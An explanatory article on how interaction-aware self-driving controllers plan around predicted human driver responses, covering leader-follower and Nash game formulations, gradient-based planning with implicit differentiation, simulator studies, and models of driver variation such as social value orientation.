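# Self-driving cars that plan around human responses: how interactive controllers work and how their influence on drivers is tested

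## How a self-driving car's plan affects the drivers around it

An interactive controller is software that plans a self-driving car's motion using a prediction of how nearby human drivers will respond to that motion. Researchers often call it an interaction-aware controller. For example, a self-driving car may have to merge because its lane is ending, while a person is driving slightly behind it in the next lane. If the car moves over now, the person will probably slow down and let it in, but if it waits, the person will drive past. A planner can ignore the car's effect on the person, but an interactive controller takes it into account.

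### The driver as a moving obstacle

The traditional approach to planning ignores the car's effect on other drivers. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes software that predicts where other vehicles will go and then plans to stay out of their way. In the merge, the software forecasts the human driver's path over the next few seconds, treats that stretch of road as occupied, and searches for a path through the remaining space. However refined the forecast is, it doesn't change with what the car is about to do. It can also be crude. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral thesis that covers the same method at greater length, lists planners that assume the other driver will hold a constant velocity, follow one of a few known trajectories, or stay within fixed bounds.

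A car that waits for other drivers to pass can merge behind them on a quiet road, but this works badly when another driver is always coming. Sadigh wrote that such cars "patiently wait" to change lanes and sit still at intersections, unable to wave the other driver through. They don't nudge into a lane to find out whether someone will yield, or creep forward at an intersection to claim their turn. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) calls this way of driving physically safe but defensive and opaque.

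In dense traffic, the car may wait indefinitely. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) analysed it for robots moving among pedestrians. The problem arises partly because predictions become less certain the further ahead the software looks. The area in which each person might be grows, and with enough people those areas cover every way forward. The planner then rejects all paths, and the robot stops or takes a long detour. Detours carry risks too. In one run in a university cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while avoiding people.

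Trautman argued that even perfect predictions of where each person will walk would not solve the problem, because forecasting each person in isolation leaves out cooperation. If two people are walking towards a robot shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave it no room, so it has to go around them, even though they would have moved apart to let it through.

The argument about pedestrians seems to hold for roads too, even though cars can't sidestep, because it requires only that the room to move comes from other people. Suppose a car is trying to merge into a line of cars whose gaps are slightly too short for another vehicle. If its planner forecasts every other car's path perfectly, but as though the merging car were not there, it will find no safe gap now or later. A large enough gap appears only if another driver makes one. This problem is still current. *When to Probe and When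 to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) names the frozen robot, along with unsafe manoeuvres in ambiguous situations, as a result of keeping prediction separate from planning.

### What changes when the planner predicts a response

An interactive controller makes a separate forecast for each plan it considers. For example, it predicts that a human driver will hold speed if the car stays behind and brake if the car moves in ahead. In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind, while one that anticipates braking merges ahead. Human drivers get a similar response from each other. Sadigh (2020) points out in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that cars already in a lane tend to slow down when a driver begins to nudge into it.

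Building such a planner takes a handful of parts, and they recur in nearly all the work on the subject.

The *state* describes the situation at one moment. In the merge, it includes the position, heading and speed of both cars, and usually the lane and road boundaries. A *control action* is what one car does in one time step, here its steering and acceleration. The next state depends on both cars' actions, but the software controls only one of the cars.

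A *reward function* is a formula that scores outcomes for one driver or car. It is usually a weighted sum of simple quantities, such as progress along the road, distance from the lane's centre and closeness to other vehicles. The weights determine how the car trades these off, so a car with a large weight on progress and a small one on keeping its distance will cut in where a car with the opposite weights would wait. Designers also assign a reward function to the human driver. Because it cannot be observed directly, they commonly estimate it from recordings of people driving, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

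The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the software plans, typically a few seconds. A short horizon keeps the computation manageable, and sensors have a limited range. In *receding-horizon planning* (also called model predictive control), the software plans to the end of the horizon, carries out only the first step, observes the new state and plans again. In the merge, the car starts to drift over, and a fraction of a second later the software plans again from what the human driver has done. This gives some protection against a wrong prediction, but only while the car still has room to go back.

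The controller predicts the human's response using a *driver model*, which takes the current state and a candidate plan for the car and returns the actions the human will take. Some driver models are fitted to data without assuming that the driver maximises a reward. For example, the model in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) maps different positions of the automated car to how hard a driver will brake or accelerate, and this map changes with how the car behaves. Driver models in the line of work that began with Sadigh and colleagues instead assume that the human chooses a *best response*, which is the action that scores highest under the human's own reward function, given what the car does.

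The merge, stripped down to two choices for each side, shows how this settles a plan.

| | Driver holds speed | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car moves in ahead** | Collision or near miss | Car gains time, driver loses a little |
| **Car waits** | Driver loses nothing, car merges behind | Both lose time |

If the car moves in ahead, the driver's best response is to brake, since a collision is far worse than a short delay. If the car waits, the driver's best response is to hold speed. The software treats this as a *leader-follower game* (a Stackelberg game), in which one party, here the car, commits first and the other then gives its best response. It compares the two outcomes and picks the one with the higher reward for the car. The car therefore moves in ahead unless its reward function penalizes the driver's delay.

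A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of plans in which no party gains by changing its own plan alone. The table contains two. In one, the car goes ahead and the driver brakes. In the other, the car waits and the driver holds speed. The Nash concept therefore doesn't determine who goes first, which a merge has to settle. Sadigh's thesis gives this as one reason for not using Nash equilibria, along with the heavy computation they require and doubt that people solve games in their heads while driving.

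Making the car the leader removes the ambiguity through a strong assumption. The driver must be able to tell what the car is about to do, which is plausible over a couple of seconds but less so over ten. The driver must also take the car's plan as fixed, so the model can't represent someone who speeds up to close the gap, hoping that the car will back off. Sadigh concedes in the thesis that the model would fail in adversarial encounters but defends it as good enough for everyday ones.

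### Influence, and everything else that happens to the driver

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines influence by comparing a robot's new plan with the plan it started from. The new plan is influential if the human behaves differently in response to it and the robot's expected reward goes up. This is more useful for testing than a broader definition that counts any reaction by the driver as influence. For example, a car influences a driver if it moves in ahead, slows the driver and travels faster than it would have by waiting. If the car instead drifts towards the lane line, startles the driver into braking and then merges behind anyway, it has changed the driver's behaviour but gained nothing, so the definition doesn't count this as influence.

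Testing against this definition requires a comparison. A driver who brakes as the car moves in may have been about to brake anyway, so the tester needs to know what the same drivers do when the car follows its original plan. The designers also choose what the reward measures. If the formula counts only progress and collisions, a rise in reward means more progress or fewer collisions, and doesn't measure the driver's state of mind.

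A car can therefore succeed in influencing a driver while leaving that driver worse off. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) compares a selfish and a courteous car changing lanes. The selfish car accelerates and merges just ahead of the human, scaring the driver into braking. The courteous car slows down and merges behind the human, who keeps a steady speed. The selfish merge meets both of Sagheb and colleagues' conditions when compared with a plan of waiting.

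The effect on the driver includes any consequence for the person in the other car, whether or not it is intended or benefits the self-driving car. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) draws on research into human-robot interaction to list what these effects might include. Workload is the mental and physical effort the driver puts into dealing with the encounter. Perceived safety is how safe the driver feels, which may differ from how close the cars came. Legibility is how accurately and confidently the driver can infer what the car will do next. The list also includes trust and whether the car follows local customs, such as letting others merge onto a motorway.

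A test of influence records where the cars went, so it reveals little about what drivers noticed or felt. Two drivers might each slow by the same amount as a car moves in. One realized early that the car was going to merge and made room, while the other spent several seconds glancing sideways, unsure what it was doing, and braked in alarm. Their speed traces might be hard to tell apart, and the merge succeeded both times. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter has to measure something about the driver directly, by asking questions, tracking eye movements or recording signals such as heart rate.

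Scarì and colleagues found that papers proposing new controllers mostly report car-centred measures (speed and acceleration profiles, computing time, safety margins), usually from simulations with no human driver. Simulated drivers cannot report feeling unsafe, and some cannot react to the car at all because they replay recorded trajectories. Others react according to a driver model, so if the controller plans with that same model, the predicted response is bound to appear.

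Direct measurements also need a comparison, because merging takes some effort whether a human or a computer drives the other car. In a driving-simulator study at Delft University of Technology, Scarì and colleagues therefore used a human-human baseline, in which two human drivers meet in the same traffic situation.

### What "attentive" and "distracted" mean

A plan that relies on a driver's response can become dangerous if the driver doesn't respond. In the merge, the car enters a gap that is too small unless the driver brakes, and a driver looking at a phone may not brake. The moving-obstacle planner usually errs by waiting too long, while an interactive controller's own plan can lead to a collision. Receding-horizon planning helps if the car can detect the lack of braking early enough to pull back, but at first a driver who has not yet reacted looks the same as one who never will.

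Researchers have responded by having the controller distinguish attentive drivers from distracted ones, but these terms mean different things in the software and in the experiments. In the controller, they are labels for two driver models. Sadigh started from a single reward function learned from recorded driving and adjusted its weights by hand, giving the attentive driver a high weight on avoiding collisions and the distracted driver a low one. In the experiments, the terms refer to whether participants were told to watch the road or play a game on a phone while driving.

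The simulated distracted driver and a real one may behave differently. The simulated driver still observes the whole scene at every instant and chooses the best response, but gives less weight to avoiding a collision and so yields less readily. A person playing a phone game wants to avoid a collision as much as anybody, but may not see the car for two seconds and may then brake far harder than either model predicts. The simulated driver therefore resembles a pushy driver at least as much as an inattentive one. A controller could correctly label a participant as distracted and still be wrong about what that participant will do next, and avoiding a collision depends more on the prediction than on the label.

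Whether the car classifies a driver as attentive or distracted matters for safety because its plan depends on the classification. In Sadigh's lane-change example, the car merges if the human is attentive and doesn't merge if it senses that the human is distracted. Since the car cannot observe attention directly, the controller assigns a probability to each possible hidden state of the driver (its "belief") and updates these probabilities from what the driver does. The controller can also probe, which means choosing an action in order to learn about the driver's state from the reaction. The standard example is a small nudge towards the lane line. An attentive driver slows and the car completes the merge, while a distracted driver carries on and the car moves back. The nudge is safe only if it is small enough that the car can still return to its own lane when the driver does nothing.

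## Computing a plan that counts on the other driver's response

Before an interactive controller moves the car into a gap, it has to solve two nested problems. The outer problem is choosing the car's steering and acceleration over the next few seconds to get the highest score. The inner problem is working out how the other driver would respond to each candidate plan, because the plan's score depends on that response. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues published a way to solve the two problems together for continuous steering and acceleration.

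### Predicting the cars and scoring the driver

The controller first has to know where each car will be after it steers and accelerates. Sadigh describes a car by four numbers: its coordinates x and y, its heading ψ and its speed v. With μ as a friction coefficient, these equations give the rate at which each number changes:

```
dx/dt = v · cos ψ
dy/dt = v · sin ψ
dψ/dt = v · steering
dv/dt = acceleration − μ · v
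```

The first two lines move the car in the direction it is pointing. The third turns it in proportion to its speed, so a stationary car can't turn, and the fourth slows it down unless the driver keeps accelerating. The model has no tyres, so a given steering input produces the same turning circle at any speed. That seems good enough for a gentle lane change, but not for an emergency swerve. The software simulates both cars in short time steps. It assumes that their positions and speeds are known exactly and that nothing random happens, which Sadigh considers reasonable for short interactions.

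The driver's reward at each time step is a weighted sum of five features:

- closeness to the edge of the road, c₁ · exp(−c₂ · d²), where d is the distance to the edge and c₁ and c₂ are scaling constants
- distance from the middle of the lane, with a function of the same shape
- speed, (v − v_max)², where v_max is the speed limit
- heading, which measures how well the car is aligned with the road
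- closeness to the self-driving car, a smooth bump centred on that car and stretched along the direction in which it is heading.

Summing this reward over the planning horizon gives the driver's total reward, R_H. The car has its own total, R_R, built from similar features plus the designers' goals for the car.

The last feature penalizes collisions but doesn't rule them out, because the penalty is finite and a large enough gain elsewhere in the reward can outweigh it. In later experiments, Sadigh found that a car whose reward traded safety against reaching a goal sometimes came dangerously close to the human's car, and even hit it.

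Sadigh estimated the driver's weights from recordings of one person in a driving simulator, among several automated cars that followed precomputed routes. The learning method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that this person drove well by their own standards, with some noise. It treats the probability of a sequence of control actions as proportional to exp(R_H), so a sequence that scores one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. The software then searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

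Turning exp(R_H) into a probability is hard because the software must divide it by its integral over every sequence of steering and acceleration the driver could have chosen. Sadigh used an algorithm by Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun that replaces the reward near the recorded path with a quadratic approximation, for which the integral has a formula. The recorded path then only has to be better than similar paths, not better than every possible path. This suits human driving, though the results can be misleading where the driver made an obvious mistake.

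The recordings also come from only one person, and the cars around that person never reacted. They therefore show how someone drives around cars with fixed plans, which is the situation the driver model assumes, but not how two parties negotiate over a gap.

Sadigh's thesis includes a second way to learn weights, which is to ask people which of two simulated drives they prefer. After each answer, the software shifts probability towards the weights that would explain it. This method looks more useful for the car's reward than for the driver model, which needs only examples of how people drive. As Sadigh points out, people can give those examples, but they can't show a car how they want it to drive.

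### Reducing a game to two nested problems

The 2018 journal article *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* presents the method more generally. It begins by modeling the interaction between the car and the driver as a game, discusses the limits of that model, and lists the assumptions that make the problem tractable.

Sadigh's thesis describes such a game. Its state contains the positions and speeds of both cars, along with both parties' reward weights. Each party can see the physical situation but not the other's weights. A full solution would specify what each party should do in every situation, given what it has inferred about the other. Finding one requires too much computation to be practical even with a limited set of discrete actions, and Sadigh knew of no method that handles continuous ones.

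Three simplifications let a computer solve the game while the car is moving. The software learns the driver's weights beforehand and treats them as correct during the drive. It plans only a few seconds ahead. It also assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it.

Sadigh reaches the last assumption in two steps. At first, the modelled driver extrapolates the car's motion so far over the next few seconds and responds to the result. Sadigh then replaces this extrapolation with the car's actual plan, arguing that drivers can extrapolate well enough over such a short time. In *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) state explicitly that they model the driver as having access to the car's plan in advance.

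The second step matters most at the start of a manoeuvre. Suppose the car has been driving straight and plans to move over in one second. A driver who extrapolates from the car's motion expects it to continue straight, and doesn't react until it begins to turn. The modelled driver responds to the planned turn and may start braking now. The controller will therefore tend to predict a gap earlier than a real driver opens one, even if it has learned that driver's weights perfectly.

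Write u_R for the car's whole sequence of control actions over the horizon, u_H for the driver's, and x₀ for the current state. The two nested problems are then:

```
u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)
u_R*      = the u_R that maximises R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(u_R))
```

The first line is the driver's best response to a given plan. The second is the car's best plan, given that the driver will respond this way. Control engineers call such a system underactuated because the controller cannot directly command everything that moves. Here it controls the self-driving car directly and affects the other car only through the human driver's response.

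### How a small change of plan changes the response

There are too many possible plans for the software to try them all. With five time steps and two controls, a plan consists of ten numbers. If each number could take ten values, there would be ten billion plans, and the software would have to solve the driver's problem again for each one.

Sadigh and colleagues instead start from one plan and improve it using the gradient, which shows how the car's reward changes when each number in the plan changes slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient has two parts:

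```
dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (du_H*/du_R)
```

A change in the car's planned actions can affect its reward directly, even if the driver's actions stay the same. It can also affect the reward indirectly, by changing what the driver does. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle accounts for only the direct effect.

Most of this is easy to compute, because the designers wrote R_R as a formula. The difficult term is du_H*/du_R, which is how the driver's best response changes with the car's plan. The software finds that response by searching, not from a formula. It could estimate the change by altering each number in the plan and searching again, but that would take many searches for every improvement to the plan.

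A technique called implicit differentiation avoids this. At the driver's best response, R_H is at a peak, so its slope with respect to the driver's actions is zero:

```
∂R_H/∂u_H (x₀, u_R, u_H*(u_R)) = 0
```

This is true whatever the car plans, because the modelled driver finds a new peak each time. So if u_R changes slightly, the left-hand side has to remain zero. It depends on u_R in two ways, directly and through u_H*, and the two effects must cancel:

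```
(∂²R_H/∂u_H²) · (du_H*/du_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0
```

Rearranging gives the term that was missing:

```
du_H*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R)
```

The last factor measures how much a change in the car's plan alters the driver's incentive to act differently. The inverted factor contains the curvature of the driver's reward around its peak. The same incentive changes the driver's action only a little if the peak is sharp, because the driver strongly prefers one action, and much more if the peak is nearly flat.

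The order of the factors is worth checking before programming this, because they are matrices and *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State* prints them in the opposite order from Sadigh's thesis. The order above is correct if each row of du_H*/du_R corresponds to one of the driver's actions and each column to one of the car's. The reverse order gives the transposed matrix.

The derivation also requires the driver's reward to be smooth and to peak away from any hard limit. If a driver is already braking as hard as possible, the reward's slope need not be zero, and the formula may predict harder braking than is possible. Sadigh and colleagues include limits on steering and acceleration as features in the reward, so the problem has no hard constraints.

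Several peaks are harder to deal with. When a car begins to merge, a driver may do well either by braking to let it in or by accelerating past it, while anything in between is worse. The derivative describes how one of these peaks shifts as the plan changes. It doesn't show when the driver is about to switch to the other peak, which is often the most important thing to predict in a merge.

### An example with one number for each side

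A small example shows the calculation at work. Let u_R be how far the car pushes into the driver's lane, and let u_H be the driver's speed, where 1 is the speed the driver would choose with nobody pushing in. Their rewards are:

```
R_H = −(u_H − 1)² − c · u_H · u_R
R_R = −0.5 · u_R² − u_H
```

The driver dislikes departing from the preferred speed and driving fast next to a car that has pushed in. The number c is the weight on the second concern. The car's objective rewards slowing the driver down and includes a penalty for pushing in that rises with the square of the distance pushed.

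The slope of the driver's reward with respect to u_H is −2(u_H − 1) − c · u_R. Setting it to zero gives the best response, u_H = 1 − 0.5c · u_R, which changes by −0.5c per unit of u_R. The general formula gives the same rate. The second derivative of R_H with respect to u_H is −2 and the mixed derivative is −c, so du_H*/du_R = −(−2)⁻¹ · (−c) = −0.5c.

An attentive driver has c = 1 and responds with u_H = 1 − 0.5u_R. The direct part of the car's gradient is −u_R, because pushing harder directly lowers the car's score. The part that comes through the driver's response is (−1) · (−0.5) = 0.5. The total, 0.5 − u_R, is positive until u_R reaches 0.5, so the car chooses u_R = 0.5. The driver slows to 0.75, and the car scores −0.875, compared with −1 for not pushing.

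A planner that took the driver's speed as fixed would include only the −u_R term. Any push would then lower the car's reward, so the car would stay in its lane. The interactive plan lowers the driver's reward from 0 to −0.4375, and R_R does not include that loss.

Now suppose the driver is distracted, so that c is only 0.2.

| Driver | Car's push | Driver's speed | Car's score |
|---|---|---|---|
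| Either | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Attentive (c = 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.875 |
| Distracted (c = 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.95 | −1.075 |
| Distracted (c = 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.995 |

The push that worked on the attentive driver now leaves the car worse off than not pushing, because it helps only when c is above 0.5. With c known to be 0.2, the car would push by just 0.1 and gain almost nothing. The car therefore benefits from finding out which driver it faces, which is the reason for probing.

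This R_R has no penalty for a collision, so the numbers understate the danger. On a road, whether a driver is at 0.75 or 0.95 may determine whether a space is open or occupied.

### Searching and replanning

With the gradient available, any method that climbs uphill will do. Sadigh and colleagues use L-BFGS, a standard optimization algorithm. A gradient shows which way to change the plan but not how far. L-BFGS works out the distance from the way the gradient changed over its last few steps, without computing all the second derivatives of the car's reward. At every time step, the controller does the following:

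1. It observes the positions, headings and speeds of both cars.
2. It takes a candidate plan and searches for the driver's best response to it.
3. It computes the car's reward and the gradient, including the part that comes through the driver.
4. L-BFGS changes the plan, and the controller repeats steps 2 and 3 until the reward stops improving.
5. The car carries out the first control action of the plan, and the controller starts again.

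The search finds the best plan near its starting point, which may not be the best overall. Merging ahead and merging behind can both be local peaks, separated by plans that lead to a collision. A search that starts from a plan to stay behind may never reach a plan to go ahead, even if going ahead scores higher. Running the search from several different starting plans and keeping the best result is a sensible precaution.

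Replanning lets the controller detect that a driver has failed to brake, but it doesn't change the weights in the driver model. The controller therefore still predicts the driver is about to brake, and it can repeat this mistake at every step until the gap is gone. It would have to update the driver model during the encounter to learn from the missing response.

Replanning also weakens the car's position as leader. The modelled driver responds to the whole plan as if the car were committed to it, but the car carries out only the first fraction of a second before replanning. People who often encounter such cars might notice that they back off.

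The nested search is also slow. Sadigh and colleagues described their implementation as close to real-time and said that it needed to be more efficient. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) found that, in simulated driving scenarios, planning with a nested model of this type took roughly four times as long as planning with the simplest driver model, which fixes its prediction before the car plans. The paper proposes switching between models during the drive to reduce planning time.

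### The manoeuvres that came out

Sadigh tried the method on a simulated driver in three situations, each time adding one term to the car's reward.

In one motorway test, the two cars were in separate lanes and the extra term penalized the square of the human's speed. The self-driving car moved in front of the human, predicting that the human would brake. In another test, the car began ahead of the human in the same lane, and the extra term rewarded getting the human to move left or right. The car positioned itself across two lanes, leaving a third lane open for the human. At an intersection, where the aim was for the human to cross first, the car backed up slightly.

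Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. Nothing in the controller represents signalling, even though reversing at a junction looks like a courteous signal. The car probably reverses because of the shape of the collision feature, whose bump extends ahead of the car into the junction and lowers the human's reward for driving across. When the car reverses, the bump moves back with it, and crossing becomes the human's best response. Real drivers may cross because they have more room or because they read the movement as an invitation, and the model would predict the same thing in both cases.

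In these three cases the designers, not the car, chose the effect on the human, and the optimization found a way to produce it. When Sadigh and colleagues instead gave the car the plain goal of reaching its destination quickly, it again merged in front of the human. This second result is better evidence of what such a car would do in traffic, because ordinary designers want the car to make progress, not to slow anybody down. The 2018 article also analyses how the manoeuvres change with the cars' starting situation.

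### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh then repeated the three situations with ten people, eight men and two women, all with at least two years of driving experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car in a two-dimensional simulator that showed the road from above.

In the study's control condition, the car's reward was similar to the one learned for human drivers, which favored avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the experimental condition, the reward also included the extra term for an effect on the human. Sadigh measured that effect and predicted that it would be stronger when the car planned for it.

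The prediction held in all three situations. On the motorway, participants' squared speed was significantly lower when the car planned to slow them down (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). They braked when the car merged in front of them, whereas their speed kept rising in the control condition. In the lane test, the car's reward also had a significant effect (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001). Participants drove further left than in the control condition when the reward favoured the left (p < 0.0001), and further right when it favoured the right (p < 0.001). At the intersection, significantly more participants crossed first when the car planned to get them to do so (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

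These test statistics are large, but they come from many observations of the same ten people. They are good evidence that the car affected these participants and much weaker evidence about how widely drivers differ, which is the most important thing to establish for a controller that uses a single set of learned weights. Sadigh also plotted the participants' driving beside that of a simulated driver who matched the model perfectly. On the motorway, people moved in the predicted direction but did not follow the predicted path.

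The comparison doesn't show how much the nested calculation contributed. The control car had no reason to cut in front of anyone, and the study didn't include a car that followed a simple script for cutting in, which would probably have made participants brake as well. The study therefore supports the claim that the planned manoeuvres affect people roughly as planned, but it doesn't show whether a controller needs a model of the driver's best response to find manoeuvres that work. The 2018 article comes closer to answering that question, reporting that a car planning in this way is more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle.

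In this study, the car could succeed without arriving any sooner, because the extra term rewarded it for slowing the human driver. Slowing the driver meets Sagheb and colleagues' definition of influence, but only because the designers had written that influence into the reward.

The view from above may also have helped the controller. Participants could see the self-driving car without checking a mirror or turning their heads, so they could notice the start of a manoeuvre almost at once. This is close to what the model assumes about drivers, but drivers in real cars have a poorer view.

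Sadigh writes that before the method could be used on roads, it would need, among other things, more emphasis on safety, a longer planning horizon and a driver model that allows for differences between people. Sadigh considers it an even bigger limitation that the method handles only one human driver. In a busy merge, when one driver brakes to let the self-driving car in, the driver behind must brake too. Each driver's best response then depends on what the other does, so the inner problem changes from a simple search for one person's best action to a game between the human drivers.

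## Choosing the game and the car's objective

The controller that Sadigh and colleagues built always moves first, plans a few seconds ahead and uses the same weights for every driver. Its reward leaves out the driver's losses unless the designers include them. Researchers explored several alternatives to these design choices in 2018 and 2019, and some planners published since 2025 combine these alternatives with predictors trained on recorded traffic.

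### Who moves first

Assigning rewards to the merge shows how much the outcome depends on who moves first. In each cell, the first number is the car's reward and the second is the driver's.

| | Driver holds speed | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car moves in ahead** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Car waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If the car leads, the driver's best responses are the same as before. The driver brakes if the car moves in and holds speed if it waits. The car gets 3 by moving in and 1 by waiting, so it moves in. If the driver led instead, the driver would hold speed and get 3, and the car would wait and get 1. Each party gets two more points by leading than by following, and the payoffs don't determine which of them leads.

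Giving the lead to the car makes it assertive because the crash in the top left cell no longer affects its choice. Suppose there is a probability p that the driver will hold speed whatever the car does. Moving in is then worth 3(1 − p) − 10p, or 3 − 13p, while waiting is still worth 1, so the car should move in only if p is below 2/13, or about 15%. A leader-follower planner with a perfectly responsive driver model behaves as if p were zero. Raising the car's penalty for a crash from 10 to 1,000 would lower the threshold to about 0.2%, but it wouldn't change this planner's decision, because it predicts no crash.

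In simultaneous play, neither party commits first, and the software looks for a Nash equilibrium. The merge has three. In two of them, one party goes ahead and the other gives way. In the third, both choose at random, each giving way with probability 11/14. They then crash in about 5% of encounters, and each can expect a reward of only about 0.2, while even the party that gives way in the other two equilibria gets 1.

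Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, chose simultaneous play because it is often unclear which driver should lead. They consider the leader-follower game suitable for some situations, such as a four-way stop, where the order of arrival determines who goes first. Elsewhere, they use iterative best response, in which the leader readjusts to the follower, then the follower to the leader, repeatedly until neither changes plan.

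In the merge, the outcome of this procedure depends on whose plan is revised first. In the starting plan, the car moves in and the driver holds speed. If the car's plan is revised first, the car waits and the driver continues. If the driver's plan is revised first, the driver brakes and the car goes ahead. Both outcomes are equilibria. Schwarting and colleagues' software avoids this iteration, which can take too many steps, by combining all the parties' optimality conditions into one problem. But it solves that problem locally, so the starting point may still affect who goes first.

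Planners that assume simultaneous play can be overconfident too. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, point out that many such planners compute a single equilibrium and assume everyone will follow it. If the car follows an equilibrium in which it goes first while the driver follows one in which the driver goes first, they crash. A leader-follower planner tends to err by pushing in, whereas a Nash planner may push in or hang back depending on which equilibrium it finds, which probably makes its mistakes harder for a tester to anticipate.

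Sometimes a vehicle's best action doesn't depend on what the other vehicle does. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) illustrates this with a payoff table for merging, in which one vehicle gets 2 or 5 for yielding, depending on the other's action, and 1 or 3 for accelerating. Yielding is better in both cases, so this vehicle doesn't need to predict the other's action. Lin and Tian note that such dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic.

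Researchers are still developing Nash planners. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a version of the equilibrium in which shared constraints, such as avoiding a collision, jointly limit the parties' plans. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) measures real interactions between vehicles to investigate whether traffic follows any of these games.

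### How far ahead to reason

A longer horizon lets a planner find manoeuvres whose benefits come only later. It also makes the car's lead less plausible, because the driver has to know the car's plan further in advance. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) limits the lead to half a second at a time. In its game, the car commits to an action, the driver responds, both cars move, and half a second later the car chooses again. The modelled driver also considers how the car will react, so the driver can hold speed to make the car back off.

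Solving this game with precise vehicle motion would take too long, so the car uses two planners. The strategic planner covers five seconds in ten steps. It describes the state of the traffic with three numbers instead of eight: the distance between the cars along the road, the difference in their speeds, and the self-driving car's position across the road. The tactical planner uses detailed vehicle dynamics but covers only half a second, in five steps.

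The strategic planner starts at the end of the five seconds and works backwards through a grid of about 74,000 situations. For every action open to the car, it scores each of the driver's possible responses and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(score). The modelled driver therefore usually picks a good response, but not always. Averaging over the responses gives the expected reward for each of the car's actions, and the planner stores the best of these as the value V of the situation. The tactical planner then adds this value to the end of its own short plan:

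```
R_R = (sum of the car's rewards over 0.5 s) + V(situation after 0.5 s)
```

Looking up V in a table is fast, but somebody has to compute the table beforehand for each kind of situation the car might meet. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, so Fisac and colleagues considered only one human driver.

The tests used a simulated two-lane motorway with a simulated human driver, and a manoeuvre counted as successful if the car overtook the human and merged in front. When the car started behind in the next lane, it overtook but never merged with the tactical planner alone, and did both with the combined planner. When it started behind in the same lane, the car with only the tactical planner accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. With the combined planner, it overtook, reaching 39.94 m/s, almost 5 m/s above its target speed. With a more detailed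 version, which also tracked the human's position across the road, the car first tailgated the human to try to prompt a lane change and went around only if that failed.

A longer horizon alone did not produce these results. Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner's horizon to two seconds and started its search from several steering plans. This made the planner too slow for real-time use, and it still failed to overtake. Behind a driver who kept to 24 m/s, it had to brake abruptly because at every step it predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second.

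They also tested du_H*/du_R, the term through which Sadigh's method accounts for the driver's response, which they had left out of the main tests. When they included it, the car tried to merge before it had passed the human, and the two collided. In some other situations the term made no difference. These results show how a car can hit someone by relying on a response that hasn't begun, but we can't use them to estimate how often Sadigh's controller would crash. They come from a few simulated manoeuvres with a different planner from Sadigh's, against a driver model that foresaw the car's path for only half a second.

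The strategic planner has a setting for how closely the driver follows the model. The software multiplies the driver's scores by this setting before converting them into probabilities, so a low setting makes good and bad responses almost equally likely. The car overtook when the setting was 1 and stayed behind when it was below 0.3. A designer can use the setting to represent something like the probability p in the merge example, but the right value has to come from data on real drivers.

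### How drivers differ

A single set of weights can't describe both a driver who makes room and one who closes the gap. Schwarting and colleagues borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how much weight people give to other people's outcomes. They express it as an angle φ:

```
g₁ = cos(φ₁) · r₁ + sin(φ₁) · r₂
```

Here r₁ is the driver's own reward, r₂ is the other party's, and g₁ is what the driver tries to maximize. At 0° the driver is egoistic and considers only r₁. At 45° the driver is prosocial and weighs both equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and considers only r₂. At −45° the driver is competitive and tries to do better than the other party.

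In the merge example, suppose the driver decides who goes first. Holding speed gives the driver 3 and the car 1, while braking gives the driver 1 and the car 3. The driver brakes if cos φ + 3 sin φ is greater than 3 cos φ + sin φ, which is true when φ is above 45°. If the car's lane is about to end, waiting might be worth −1 to the car instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 27°, so a less generous driver would also make room.

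The car estimates a driver's angle from the driver's motion. It predicts a path for each of several candidate angles, then assigns higher probability to the angles whose paths are closer to the one the driver takes. Schwarting and colleagues tested the resulting predictions on 92 recorded merges from NGSIM, a set of vehicle trajectories filmed on American highways. The baseline they used for comparison treats other vehicles as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

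| Prediction method | Squared position error, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.000 |
| Nash game, all drivers egoistic | 0.947 |
| Nash game, best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Nash game, angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

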